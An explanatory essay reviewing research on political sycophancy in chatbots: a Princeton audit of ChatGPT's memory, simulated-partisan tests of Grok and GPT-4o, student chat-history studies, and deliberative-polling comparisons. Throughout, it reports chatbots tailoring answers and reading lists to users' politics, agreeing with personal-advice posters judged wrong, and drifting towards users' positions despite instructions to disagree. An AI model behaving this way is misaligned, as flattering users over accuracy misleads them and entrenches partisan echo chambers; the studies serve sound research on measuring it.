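Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tested ChatGPT in people's own accounts. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, it recruited 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent prepared questions through each account, so ChatGPT could use any information it had stored about that person. Participants told the researchers which party they supported, but the researchers did not share this with ChatGPT. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration ("How have the tariffs affected the country?"), whom to vote for, and local election news.

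The extension asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then scored every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

Asking twice in each setting is necessary because ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice. Suppose that, with memory off, its answers about tariffs score 0 half the time and −1 the other half. Two such answers will differ by 0.5 points on average, although nothing about the user has changed. An audit that asked once with memory and once without would find this gap even if memory did nothing. With two answers in each setting, researchers can measure the random gap and subtract it:

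effect of memory = average gap between an answer with memory and one without − average gap between two answers in the same setting

If memory lowers every score by one point, answers with memory score −1 or −2, and the average gap between the settings rises to 1. Subtracting the 0.5 due to random variation leaves 0.5.

In the real audit, answers with memory differed from answers without it by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale. The effect was largest for questions about news. Memory also moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. If the shift was the same size for both parties, memory moved the answers that Democrats and Republicans received about 0.20 standard deviations further apart, or a little under 0.2 points on a scale six points wide.

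The figure of 0.10 counts only movement towards the user's party, while 0.12 counts any change in slant. Moving every answer 0.10 towards the user's party could widen the average gap by at most 0.10, and usually by much less, because some answers would move closer to those given without memory. In the tariff example, a shift of a whole point added only half a point to the gap. So memory probably did more than shift every answer slightly. It may have moved some answers a long way, moved others away from the user's party, or made ChatGPT less consistent.

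Two published examples show large shifts when memory was turned on, on a scale where 0 is balanced and negative scores favour Democrats. A Republican who cared most about the cost of prescription drugs asked whom to vote for in Ohio's Senate race, and the answer's score went from −1.5 to 0. A Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy asked about Michigan's race, and the score went from 0 to −3. Memory made the Republican's answer more balanced and the Democrat's answer much less balanced, but both changes count as movement towards the user's party.

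The answer to the Democrat recommended the Democratic candidate, but the judges found outright recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about whom to vote for. Both came with memory on, but that would happen about a quarter of the time even if memory made no difference.

The slant is an example of perspective sycophancy in a product that people use, and most of it came from what the answers emphasised. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, although the Center for Information Technology Policy notes that answers with memory were 3 per cent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

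The audit may miss some of the ways ChatGPT adapts. Even with memory off, ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location, so it could still adapt to those. Each question was also worded the same with memory on and off, so the comparison can't detect adaptation to political cues in the question itself, such as a user saying they care most about protecting democracy. And because the extension sent prepared questions, the audit didn't test whether ChatGPT changes its answers when users disagree. The Center calls its analysis preliminary and warns that the numbers may change.

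### Simulated partisans who argue

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, tested chatbots on simulated users who did argue. In January and February 2026, they had a DeepSeek language model play people with five kinds of politics, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive. Each could be confrontational, curious or sympathetic, making 15 characters. The characters talked to Grok and OpenAI's GPT-4o about immigration, election integrity and vaccines, and the researchers ran each character 100 times. The characters never named their ideology, but they had instructions to win the chatbot over to their views.

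*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved towards endorsing the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. The simulated user judged the outcome, ending the conversation with one codeword if it thought it had convinced the chatbot and another if it thought it never would. The share of conversations that ended in agreement ranged from 50 to 98 per cent across characters.

Agreement could also have arisen because the simulated users gave way to the chatbot. The researchers used GPT-4o to check the conversations for this. For most combinations of character and topic, the simulated user kept its position in more than 85 per cent of conversations, and the confrontational characters almost never changed position.

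This check doesn't show that the chatbots changed their positions, because they may have agreed from the start. The mainstream liberal believed that American elections are overwhelmingly secure and that medical professionals and regulators should determine whether vaccines are safe. A chatbot that wasn't sycophantic could accept both. The right-wing populist believed, among other things, that people have a right to question official medical claims. Many liberals would accept that too, and it is compatible with the mainstream liberal's view that vaccine conspiracy theories threaten public health. A chatbot could therefore agree with much of what each side said without contradicting itself.

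Bisbee and colleagues treat agreement in more than half of conversations as evidence of pandering. Measuring how often a chatbot endorses the same claim when talking to someone who rejects it would be more informative. Some of their other tests come close to this, because they give the chatbot the same request regardless of which character it had been talking to.

Recommendations differed sharply between characters. Grok made 95 per cent of its suggestions of right-leaning news outlets to the two conservative characters, and 81 per cent of its suggestions of left-leaning outlets to the two liberal ones, as classified by the ratings company AllSides. GPT-4o also tailored its suggestions, but it recommended liberal and centrist outlets more widely. Grok recommended books by the economist Thomas Piketty only to the progressive activist, and both chatbots recommended George Orwell's books mostly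 to the right-wing populist. Users who follow such recommendations will read different things even if the chatbot's answers are identical.

Answers to factual questions differed much less. The chatbots' answers barely varied when the researchers asked what mainly causes global warming or whether vaccines do more harm than good. GPT-4o's answers varied more when the researchers asked, after each conversation, whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. It gave a flat "no" to the right-wing populist 60 to 70 per cent of the time, and to centrists and liberals more than 85 per cent of the time. Its softer answers usually mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before adding that investigations had found no evidence.

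When the researchers asked the chatbots to rate their confidence in the same facts from 0 to 100, the ratings also differed. Even so, committed partisans who had argued with a chatbot for a whole conversation mostly got the same facts from it afterwards. This fits Matthews's theory of a common picture of reality better than the figure of 60 to 90 per cent suggests, although the separate reading lists are evidence against it.

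### How quickly chatbots adapt and how long it lasts

Bisbee and colleagues found that chatbots adapted early in a conversation. They converted each simulated user's message and the chatbot's reply into lists of numbers and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The average similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the character, and then rose by only 0.0016 with each turn. Most of the rise came from the right-wing populist, whose conversations started with less similar language and converged quickly.

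Some of the adaptation carried over when the user changed the subject. Cosine similarity rose by another 0.0055 with each new political topic, even after the researchers accounted for conversation length. This effect is very small, and cosine similarity is a loose measure of agreement, since "vaccines are safe" and "vaccines are not safe" share a subject and can receive similar scores.

These small increases make a steadily strengthening feedback loop seem less likely, at least within one conversation. They are consistent with a chatbot that quickly works out what kind of person it is talking to and then changes its answers little. But *AI Pandering* also reports that replies sometimes escalated to encouraging users to act on their views, which a similarity measure might miss.

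### Vocabulary in real conversations

Bisbee and colleagues describe the estimates from their simulated users as an upper bound, because real people express their politics less clearly and consistently. They therefore looked for similar behaviour in WildChat, a public collection that includes about 838,000 English-language conversations between people and ChatGPT. They listed 60 pairs of partisan terms for the same thing, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker". After excluding conversations in which the user had asked for a particular political perspective, they scored the user's words and ChatGPT's words separately in each conversation, from −1 (only liberal terms) to +1 (only conservative terms).

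Across 7,674 political conversations, a one-point rise in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point rise in ChatGPT's. At that rate, replies to users who used only conservative terms would score about 0.64 points higher than replies to users who used only liberal terms. The slope was almost the same among conversations on the same topic, from the same country and with the same model.

Repeating a user's terms is partly ordinary conversational manners. If someone asks how the death tax works, a reply that uses the phrase "death tax" doesn't endorse abolishing it. The slope was even steeper, at about 0.42, when comparing different conversations by the same person. ChatGPT therefore seems to have been responding to the wording of each conversation, which wouldn't require knowing who the user was. Many of these users switched between conservative and liberal vocabulary from one conversation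 to the next, perhaps to test the technology.

Even in a chatbot with no memory, this kind of mirroring could still create a personal echo chamber if people consistently phrase their questions the way their party does. But the conversations were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old.

### Two weeks of students' conversations

The simulated partisans made their politics unusually clear to chatbots. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined what a chatbot can do with an ordinary person's chat history. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask. They sent an average of 90 messages each, many about coursework, writing and everyday life.

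The researchers then asked GPT 4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to explain one policy the government could adopt on each of ten issues, including immigration, abortion and taxes. For each issue, one of the models wrote two explanations, one with the student's full history and one without it. The student rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 4 (very similar).

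Having the history made no significant difference by itself. The average rating rose by 0.18 for Claude and fell by 0.04 for GPT, and chance could easily explain both changes. The result depended on whether the model could work out the student's politics. Jain and colleagues had each model describe the student's political views, and the student scored the description from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate). If the model declined to guess, the score was 0. Each additional point was associated with an increase in perspective sycophancy of 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT, which amounts to a difference of 0.40 for Claude and 0.24 for GPT between a very accurate description and no guess.

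GPT guessed political views reasonably accurately for 71 per cent of the students, and Claude for 45 per cent. Two weeks of mostly non-political use was often enough, so people who never discuss politics with a chatbot can still reveal their views to it.

The link between accurate guesses and higher ratings has another possible explanation. Students whose politics were easy to guess might also have liked the explanations written without their history, perhaps because their views were close to the models' usual answers. The regression that Jain and colleagues set out has no term for this, so some of the effect may come from which students' politics the models guessed correctly rather than from how the models used those guesses.

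Students gave the two explanations different ratings in 48 per cent of cases, but personalisation may not have caused all of these differences. The request let the model choose any policy, so even with no history it might propose a carbon tax in one answer about climate change and subsidies for nuclear power in the next, and the same student could rate them differently. Jain and colleagues showed each student only one explanation of each kind per issue, so they could not subtract this random variation as the Princeton researchers did.

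### Agreement sycophancy in personal advice

Jain and colleagues also tested agreement sycophancy, using personal advice instead of politics. They used ten conflicts in which members of a Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered with no history, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile, a summary of those conversations. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

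| Model | Sycophantic answers without history | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |

For Claude, GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini, a short profile of the user had a much larger effect than the full conversations it summarised. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction may matter more than the information in the profile. If so, a company could reduce the effect by rewriting the instruction, without removing the chatbot's memory.

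Some of the increase did not depend on information about the students. When the researchers filled the history with artificial conversations that contained no personal details, sycophancy still rose by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama. A long history may make some models more agreeable regardless of its content.

GPT 5.1 did not become significantly more sycophantic with either kind of history, but it was already sycophantic in 41 per cent of answers without any history. Removing a chatbot's memory would therefore not stop it from agreeing with a political opinion that the user states in the question.

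### Why the results differ so much

Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. *AI Pandering* measured how often chatbots ended up agreeing with a user, regardless of what they would have told anyone else, and found rates of 60 to 90 per cent. The Princeton audit measured how much the answers given to the same person changed, and found a change of 0.10 standard deviations. A chatbot that accepted three quarters of all political claims from everybody would have a high rate of agreement, but memory would have no effect on that rate.

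The chatbots also had very different amounts of information about users' politics. The simulated partisans repeated their views throughout the conversation, while many of the Princeton participants may never have mentioned politics to ChatGPT. If ChatGPT could infer the politics of only a quarter of them, and shifted only the answers it gave those people, by 0.40 standard deviations, the average shift would still be 0.10. These numbers are illustrative, but Jain and colleagues' finding that perspective sycophancy depends on how well the model can infer the user's views makes it likely that the effect is concentrated in this way. The people who talk to chatbots about politics most often would then receive much more slanted answers than the average suggests.

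A chatbot also has more chances to give in during a long argument than when answering a single question. Anthropic's study of personal guidance found sycophancy twice as often in conversations where the user pushed back, and the simulated partisans had instructions to keep pushing.

The results may also depend on the age of the models. The largest estimates come from Grok and from GPT-4o, which OpenAI had to make less agreeable in April 2025. The Princeton researchers tested ChatGPT as it was in November 2026. Newer models may well adapt less, but nobody has shown this for politics by running the same test on old and new models. Without that comparison, a smaller effect in a newer model could be due to better training or to easier questions.

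Simulated users make such repeated testing much easier. Abazorius (2026), in *Q&A*, describes the LLM Election Observatory, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project that put the same election questions to several chatbots every few days and tracked how the answers varied with the simulated user's location, party and identity. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that the team thinks it is too early for firm conclusions about bias. The Princeton researchers argue that such audits often miss how people really use chatbots, because the audits usually reach the model through a programming interface, which bypasses the consumer product's memory and standing instructions.

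The Princeton audit is therefore the best guide to how ChatGPT now answers a single political question. The answer depends only slightly on who is asking, which favours shared-source convergence. The audit is a poor guide to long arguments. The evidence on those comes from older models and relies on a simulated user's own judgement that it had won the argument.

### Developers' tests of even-handedness

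Digital Trends reports that after The Washington Post tested several chatbots for political lean, Google said it builds Gemini to avoid favouring any ideology, Anthropic said it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally, and OpenAI said ChatGPT is objective by default. But a chatbot that is neutral by default can still adapt its answers once it knows something about the user.

Companies have also published their own tests. In one that Anthropic released in November 2025, a model receives pairs of requests that differ only in their politics, such as one for an essay defending a Democratic policy and one for an essay defending a Republican policy. The test compares how fully and willingly the model responds to each. It can detect a model that writes three good paragraphs for one side and a grudging summary for the other, but a model that tells both sides what they want to hear could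 score very well because it would help both equally.

A test that OpenAI published in October 2025 comes closer to measuring sycophancy. OpenAI worded questions on the same topic in several ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and checked the answers for faults that included amplifying the question's slant. The test covers adaptation to a single message but, like Anthropic's test, does not examine the effect of months of remembered conversations, which the Princeton researchers set out to measure.

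Developers could close much of this gap by running the same questions with histories from users of different parties, several times each, and publishing how much the answers differ. Cen, one of the MIT researchers who studied language models during the 2024 election, told Fortune (2025) that it could be better for chatbots to begin with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation develop from there. Everyone would then start from much the same information, although someone who wanted agreement could still ask for it in the next message.

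## What an ordinary political conversation with a chatbot does

ChatGPT now gives people with different politics much the same answer to a single political question, but they could still draw different conclusions from it. If a chatbot without special instructions encourages deliberation, its users' opinions should change as people's opinions do in a deliberative poll. Researchers have made that comparison in one large experiment.

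### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had time to study it. America in One Room, which took place in Dallas in September 2019, followed the usual steps:

1. The organisers surveyed a random sample of registered voters, of whom 523 completed the event. A control group of 844 answered the same surveys but did nothing else.
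2. Participants read a briefing with the arguments for and against each proposal, which experts with opposing views had checked.
3. They discussed the proposals in groups of about 13, with a moderator who kept their own opinions out of it.
4. Each group agreed on questions for a panel of experts who disagreed with one another.
5. Participants answered the survey again in private. Nobody voted, and the groups did not have to reach agreement.

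Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, argue that the design counteracts two tendencies that could have driven people apart. Partisans tend to pick holes in arguments they dislike and accept the ones they like, and discussion among like-minded people often makes them more extreme. Under this design, participants hear both sides, and people who expect to explain themselves to others care more about being accurate.

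The voters considered 47 proposals, and Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 as extremely polarised. On these, most Democrats and most Republicans took opposite sides, and at least 15 per cent of each party had chosen the most extreme answer. The party averages moved closer together on 22 of the 26. The table shows five examples, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
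|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.10 → 7.94 | 3.50 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

On refugees, the minimum wage and savings bonds, both parties moved in the same direction, and the gap narrowed because one moved further. Democrats became less keen on some expensive programmes after discussing the national debt, and Republicans became more sympathetic to immigrants. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less polarised proposals, so deliberation seems to narrow the gap mainly where it is wide.

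Affective polarisation fell too. On the feeling thermometer, Democrats rated Republicans 13 points higher after the weekend, and Republicans rated Democrats 14 points higher. Neither party's rating of its own side changed much, and the control group's ratings barely moved. The changes in policy views did not last as well. About ten months later they had largely faded, according to Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*

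Fishkin and colleagues also mention earlier deliberative polls in which researchers tested the parts of the process separately. Participants who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. Chatbots may therefore not have the same effect as deliberation, because they supply information and conversation but no fellow citizens.

### The same proposals with a chatbot

DeliberationBench (Hewitt and colleagues, March 2026) used questions from deliberative polls but had participants talk to a chatbot instead of to each other. The study took 65 proposals from four American polls, including America in One Room, and recruited 4,088 Americans online. Each participant gave their opinions on one of 12 topics before and after talking to one of six models: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Llama 4 Scout or Grok 4.

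About three quarters of the participants discussed their topic. The rest were a control group that talked about travel, so the researchers could separate the effect of discussing a policy from the effects of using a chatbot or answering the same questions twice.

The researchers' only instruction to the chatbots in the policy discussions was not to reveal their name or maker. Participants could edit a ready-made opening message that asked the chatbot to be a "discussion partner" and help them explore their own views. On average they sent 6.6 messages and talked for ten minutes. About 72 per cent said they had enjoyed the conversation, and 44 per cent said it had changed their views.

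Chatbot users' average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as opinion had in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues calculated the average change on each proposal and checked whether the proposals that gained support among deliberators also gained it among chatbot users. They found a significant association for proposals about American policy (p = 0.02) and about how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01). A p-value of 0.02 means that if there were no real association, one at least this strong would appear about 2 per cent of the time. The control group showed no significant association (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

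The association also held within each party and among people who started with different opinions. The six models had similar effects on average opinion, even though participants rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the others.

Issue polarisation did not follow the same pattern.

| Change, on a scale from 0 to 10 | Deliberative polls | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
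| Standard deviation, American policy | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Standard deviation, chatbot policy | −0.13 | +0.10 |
| Party gap | −0.31 (p = 0.02) | +0.03 (p = 0.71) |

The standard deviation rose significantly from before to after the conversations (p < 0.01), but the rise was not significantly different from the change in the control group (p = 0.07). The comparison with the control group matters more, because answering twice can affect the spread by itself.

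The result for the party gap is more convincing, although Hewitt and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance. Working backwards from the p-value of 0.71 gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.15 to +0.2 for the change in the gap, so the result does not prove that the gap stayed the same. The conversations may have narrowed it slightly, but probably not by as much as the polls did.

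The choice of proposals left limited room for the party gap to narrow. More than half were about chatbots, a subject on which party loyalties are probably weak. The researchers left out immigration, which produced some of the largest shifts in America in One Room, because the relevant facts had changed since the polls. But six of the tax and benefit proposals were among the 26 polarised ones from Dallas, where the party gap on them fell by an average of 0.91. A fuller test of chatbots would use more issues like these.

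### How averages can match when the party gap does not

Chatbots could reproduce the average effect of deliberation without bringing the parties together, as the proposal to admit fewer refugees shows. In Dallas, support for it fell by 0.91 among Democrats and 2.33 among Republicans, an average of 1.62 if the parties are equally large. The last two rows of the table show other ways to produce the same average fall.

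| | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.30 | 7.05 | 5.18 | 3.75 |
| After deliberation in Dallas | 2.39 | 4.72 | 3.56 | 2.33 |
| If both parties had moved by 1.62 | 1.68 | 5.43 | 3.56 | 3.75 |
| If the parties had swapped movements | 0.97 | 6.14 | 3.56 | 5.17 |

The main analysis in DeliberationBench compares averages, so all three outcomes would match deliberation equally well. It could not show whether a chatbot persuades the people who start furthest from its answer, everyone equally, or mostly people who nearly agreed already. The third row is probably closest to what happened, because the association held within both parties and the gap did not change. Democrats and Republicans seem to have moved roughly in parallel.

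A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the shifts. If every shift among chatbot users had been half as large as in the polls, the correlation would have been perfect.

### Why chatbot users did not come closer together

Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible explanation, because a chatbot may be more inclined than a human opponent to tell people what they want to hear, but they did not test this. In the blog post *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt say they are not sure.

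The flat party gap does not rule out sycophancy. Suppose each user moved 0.12 points further in the direction they already leaned. If the standard deviation started at 3, it would rise by about 0.1, as it did in the experiment. If 60 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans supported the proposal, the Democrats' average would rise by 0.12 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.024, and the Republicans' would fall by the same amount. The party gap would widen by about 0.05, too little for this study to detect.

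But sycophancy cannot be the full explanation, because a chatbot that only echoed its users would not be expected to move average opinion in the same direction as deliberation does. Even a chatbot that mostly supports its users' leanings can bring people with opposite leanings closer together, as one did in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on everyday decisions.

A simpler explanation is that people responded unevenly. The effect on the spread follows from this formula:

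new variance = old variance + variance of the changes + 2 × covariance of starting answers and changes

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The covariance is negative when people with high answers tend to come down and people with low answers tend to go up. If the changes are unrelated to people's starting answers, the covariance is zero, and any variation in how much people change increases the spread.

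For example, a standard deviation of 3 gives a variance of 9. If some users change their minds more than others, and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.8, they add 0.64 to the variance. The new standard deviation is the square root of 9.64, or 3.10, which would account for the whole rise without any flattery. Changes this varied are plausible, since individual answers on American policy moved by an average of 0.94 points in one direction or the other. Users also chose their own questions, so two people who discussed the same tax might have talked about different things, whereas everyone at a deliberative poll reads the same briefing.

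Deliberation can succeed even when opinions spread further apart. *Beyond Polarization* reports that after a 2022 deliberative poll in 32 countries, the variance of opinions rose on 39 per cent of questions, compared with 3 per cent in a control group that only answered the survey twice. Deliberation also changed people's positions relative to one another. In a similar poll in 2023, about 66 per cent of pairs of participants kept the same order after deliberating, compared with 69 per cent in the control group. The difference is small, but it appeared on almost every question. Some former supporters of a proposal had become doubtful and some sceptics had come to support it, which can leave a group just as divided but for better reasons.

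The control groups in those polls also show how much measurement noise matters. In the 2023 poll, the variance fell by 9.3 per cent among people who deliberated and by 5.8 per cent among people who did not. If the standard deviation was 3, it fell by about 0.14 in the first group and 0.09 in the second, so most of the convergence happened without deliberation. This poll supplied the chatbot proposals for DeliberationBench, although Hewitt and colleagues used only its American participants. Their figure of −0.13 for the polls is not adjusted for the effect of answering the same questions twice, so comparing it with +0.10 probably exaggerates the difference between deliberation and talking to a chatbot. The figures for the party gap may have the same problem, but the control group's policy views hardly changed in America in One Room.

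The party gap most likely failed to narrow because the conversations did not include people who disagreed. A chatbot can explain why someone might oppose a national minimum wage of $15, but the Democrats in Dallas heard about it from people who lived in places with different wages and prices. Many participants there also had relatives or acquaintances who were in the country illegally, and their experiences came up in the discussions. People may give such accounts more weight than a summary of the same argument. Researchers can tell a chatbot to play a political opponent, as Kim and colleagues did, but an ordinary chatbot does this only if the user asks.

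People also spent far longer deliberating in Dallas. Each of the five issue areas had a 90-minute group discussion and a 90-minute session with experts, for a total of three hours, compared with ten minutes in the chatbot experiment. Longer conversations might narrow the gap, or they might give a sycophantic chatbot more time to adapt. DeliberationBench cannot separate the effect of time from the effect of talking with other people, because the polls had more of both.

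### What people learn

Deliberation requires people to take in information, and chatbots seem to be about as good for this as web searches. Luettgau and colleagues asked 1,147 people in the United Kingdom to research two of four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral, and others used a search engine. Before and after the research, all participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with true and false statements about all four subjects.

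Researching a subject helped people distinguish true statements from false ones. The gap between their agreement with true statements and with false ones grew by about 0.26 points more on subjects they had researched than on subjects they had not. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users.

Luettgau and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their conclusion that chatbots and search work equally well. They decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. To show that the tools are equivalent, the whole range of plausible values should fall inside those limits, but theirs runs from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots could be somewhat worse than search, or better by as much as half the effect of doing the research.

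Researching a subject also made people agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, by a similar amount with either tool. So when a chatbot moves opinion to the left, the cause may be the information available on the subject rather than a bias peculiar to chatbots. But the experiment did not measure whether people on different sides came closer. Its "extremism" measure counts people who switched sides on an issue, not how extreme their attitudes are.

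In further trials, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to support whatever the user already believed, or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what people believed, compared with GPT-4o's usual behaviour. This counts against the idea that sycophancy easily distorts people's factual beliefs. It is weaker evidence about policy opinions, and GPT-4o may already have been so sycophantic that telling it to support the user's beliefs changed little.

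How much users learn from a chatbot may depend on how actively they take part. *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) analysed 397 political conversations between a chatbot acting as a tutor and 152 people in the United States and India. When the chatbot devoted more of its replies to explanation, people gained knowledge only to the extent that they engaged with the material, for instance by reasoning about causes or expressing doubt. Their confidence in their understanding rose even without signs of such reflection. These findings are correlational, and confidence in one's understanding differs from attitude certainty, but they suggest that an explanation can leave a passive reader feeling better informed without having learned much.

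### How far the person and the chatbot each move

In a deliberative poll, the people on the other side may change their minds too. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) measured how far both the person and the chatbot shifted position during a conversation. The 266 American participants each considered one of 50 controversial questions, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers for their children. One group read a statement opposing their view and could search the web. The others debated the question with GPT-4o for at least ten minutes. In some of these debates, the chatbot also had personal information about the participant, including their age, occupation and written argument.

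The researchers had instructed the chatbot to start by opposing the participant. After the debate, they asked both to rate their agreement with the proposal. The table shows how far each moved on a five-point scale, regardless of direction.

| | Average change in the person | Average change in the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | – |
| Debated a standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
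| Debated a personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

People who debated a chatbot changed their answers only slightly more than people who read a statement, and chance could explain the difference. The chatbot's answers changed much more. In the standard group, the average distance between the participant's answer and the chatbot's fell from 3.46 points to 1.71. The chatbot usually ended up closer to neutral instead of adopting the participant's view.

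Part of this result comes from the starting positions. The chatbot began near the opposite end of the scale from the participant, so almost any change in its rating would bring the two closer. The personalised chatbot's larger movement could also be due to chance, since a rough test of the difference between the two averages gives a p-value of about 0.1. Still, the debates make it less likely that an ordinary chatbot can replace a human opponent, because this one moved towards the participant's view within ten minutes despite instructions to disagree.

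A Republican in Dallas who softened their view on refugees made the electorate slightly less divided. A conversation in which only the chatbot gives ground may feel like a compromise, but it leaves voters as divided as before. Jiang and colleagues found that participants noticed the chatbot moving towards their position but underestimated how far it had moved. Some may therefore have taken its later agreement for an independent opinion, when their own arguments had helped to produce it.

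## Experiments with chatbots built to reduce polarisation

In Jiang and colleagues' debates, GPT-4o drifted towards its users' views even though the researchers had told it to argue against those views. Other researchers have given chatbots more detailed instructions, such as telling them to challenge a user's most extreme opinion, steer users towards the middle of a scale, or speak as a typical supporter of the other party. Their experiments show how far a chatbot can moderate attitudes when its designers want it to.

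### The conspiracy experiments

Much of this work builds on a study of conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. Belief fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months. According to the Science Media Centre, the chatbot had instructions to "very effectively persuade" people, and 99 per cent of a sample of its arguments proved true when checked.

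In *Just the Facts*, the same team (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tried to find out why this worked by repeating the conversations with 2,193 people and changing one feature at a time. They warned some participants that the AI would try to change their minds and told others that they were in a debate. They told some chatbots to keep their answers short, or to inform people instead of persuading them. One group received a single tailored message instead of a conversation. The chatbots still reduced belief in every case, and the effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade without facts or arguments. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) has since extended the method to an especially old and persistent group of theories.

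These results support the idea that people respond to evidence, which deliberation requires. But the evidence contradicts most of these conspiracy theories, so a person who gave one up usually moved closer to the truth. A question such as how much aid to send Ukraine has no correct answer of that kind. The effects on political opinions have also been smaller, at about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations in the policy experiments below, compared with 0.79 and 1.15 in the original conspiracy experiments.

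### Effects on policy positions

In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel ran two experiments with 1,035 Americans in early 2025. Participants gave their views on gun regulation, the budget deficit, energy policy and the war in Ukraine, and most then talked to a version of GPT-4o-mini that argued against their most extreme view. One version was blunt, a second hedged its claims and acknowledged the participant's view, and a third did the same as the second but also asked questions, which the researchers call active listening. A control group talked to a chatbot about firefighters.

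Attitude extremity fell by 0.28 standard deviations more with the blunt chatbot than in the control group, and by 0.27 more with the listening one. The manner of arguing therefore made no detectable difference to people's positions. The second version, which was polite but asked no questions, was tested only in the first experiment, where changes in extremity did not differ significantly between groups.

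The control group is essential here because people who had only discussed firefighters must have become less extreme too. On Hruschka and Appel's measure of extremity, which runs from 0 to 5, the average fall across all participants was about 0.6 points. The effect of 0.27 standard deviations is about 0.3 points, so extremity in the control group must have fallen by something like 0.4 points. A fall is expected when researchers pick out each person's most extreme answer and ask the question again, since someone who answered at the end of the scale can only stay there or move inward.

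In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) asked 811 Americans in December 2024 what the next administration should do about Ukraine, on a scale from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Anyone who chose 4 (keep support at its current level) could not take part. The others talked with GPT-4o for six minutes. For one group, Walter instructed the chatbot to move people to 4 and gave it a list of fact-checked arguments. Walter describes the other group's chatbot as neutral, but its instructions were to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinion.

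People who talked to the first chatbot ended 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than the comparison group, an effect of about 0.42 standard deviations. About 33 per cent of them moved closer to the midpoint and 62 per cent did not change their answer. In the comparison group, 9 per cent moved closer. The table shows the averages for liberals and conservatives.

| Chatbot | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap |
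|---|---|---|---|
| Told to moderate | 4.70 → 4.53 | 2.84 → 2.95 | 1.86 → 1.58 |
| Told to validate | 4.77 → 4.83 | 2.97 → 2.99 | 1.80 → 1.84 |

The gap narrowed by 15 per cent with the first chatbot, which challenged people, and barely changed with the second. Liberals and conservatives also moved towards each other, whereas in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment with uninstructed chatbots, the two parties seem to have moved roughly in parallel.

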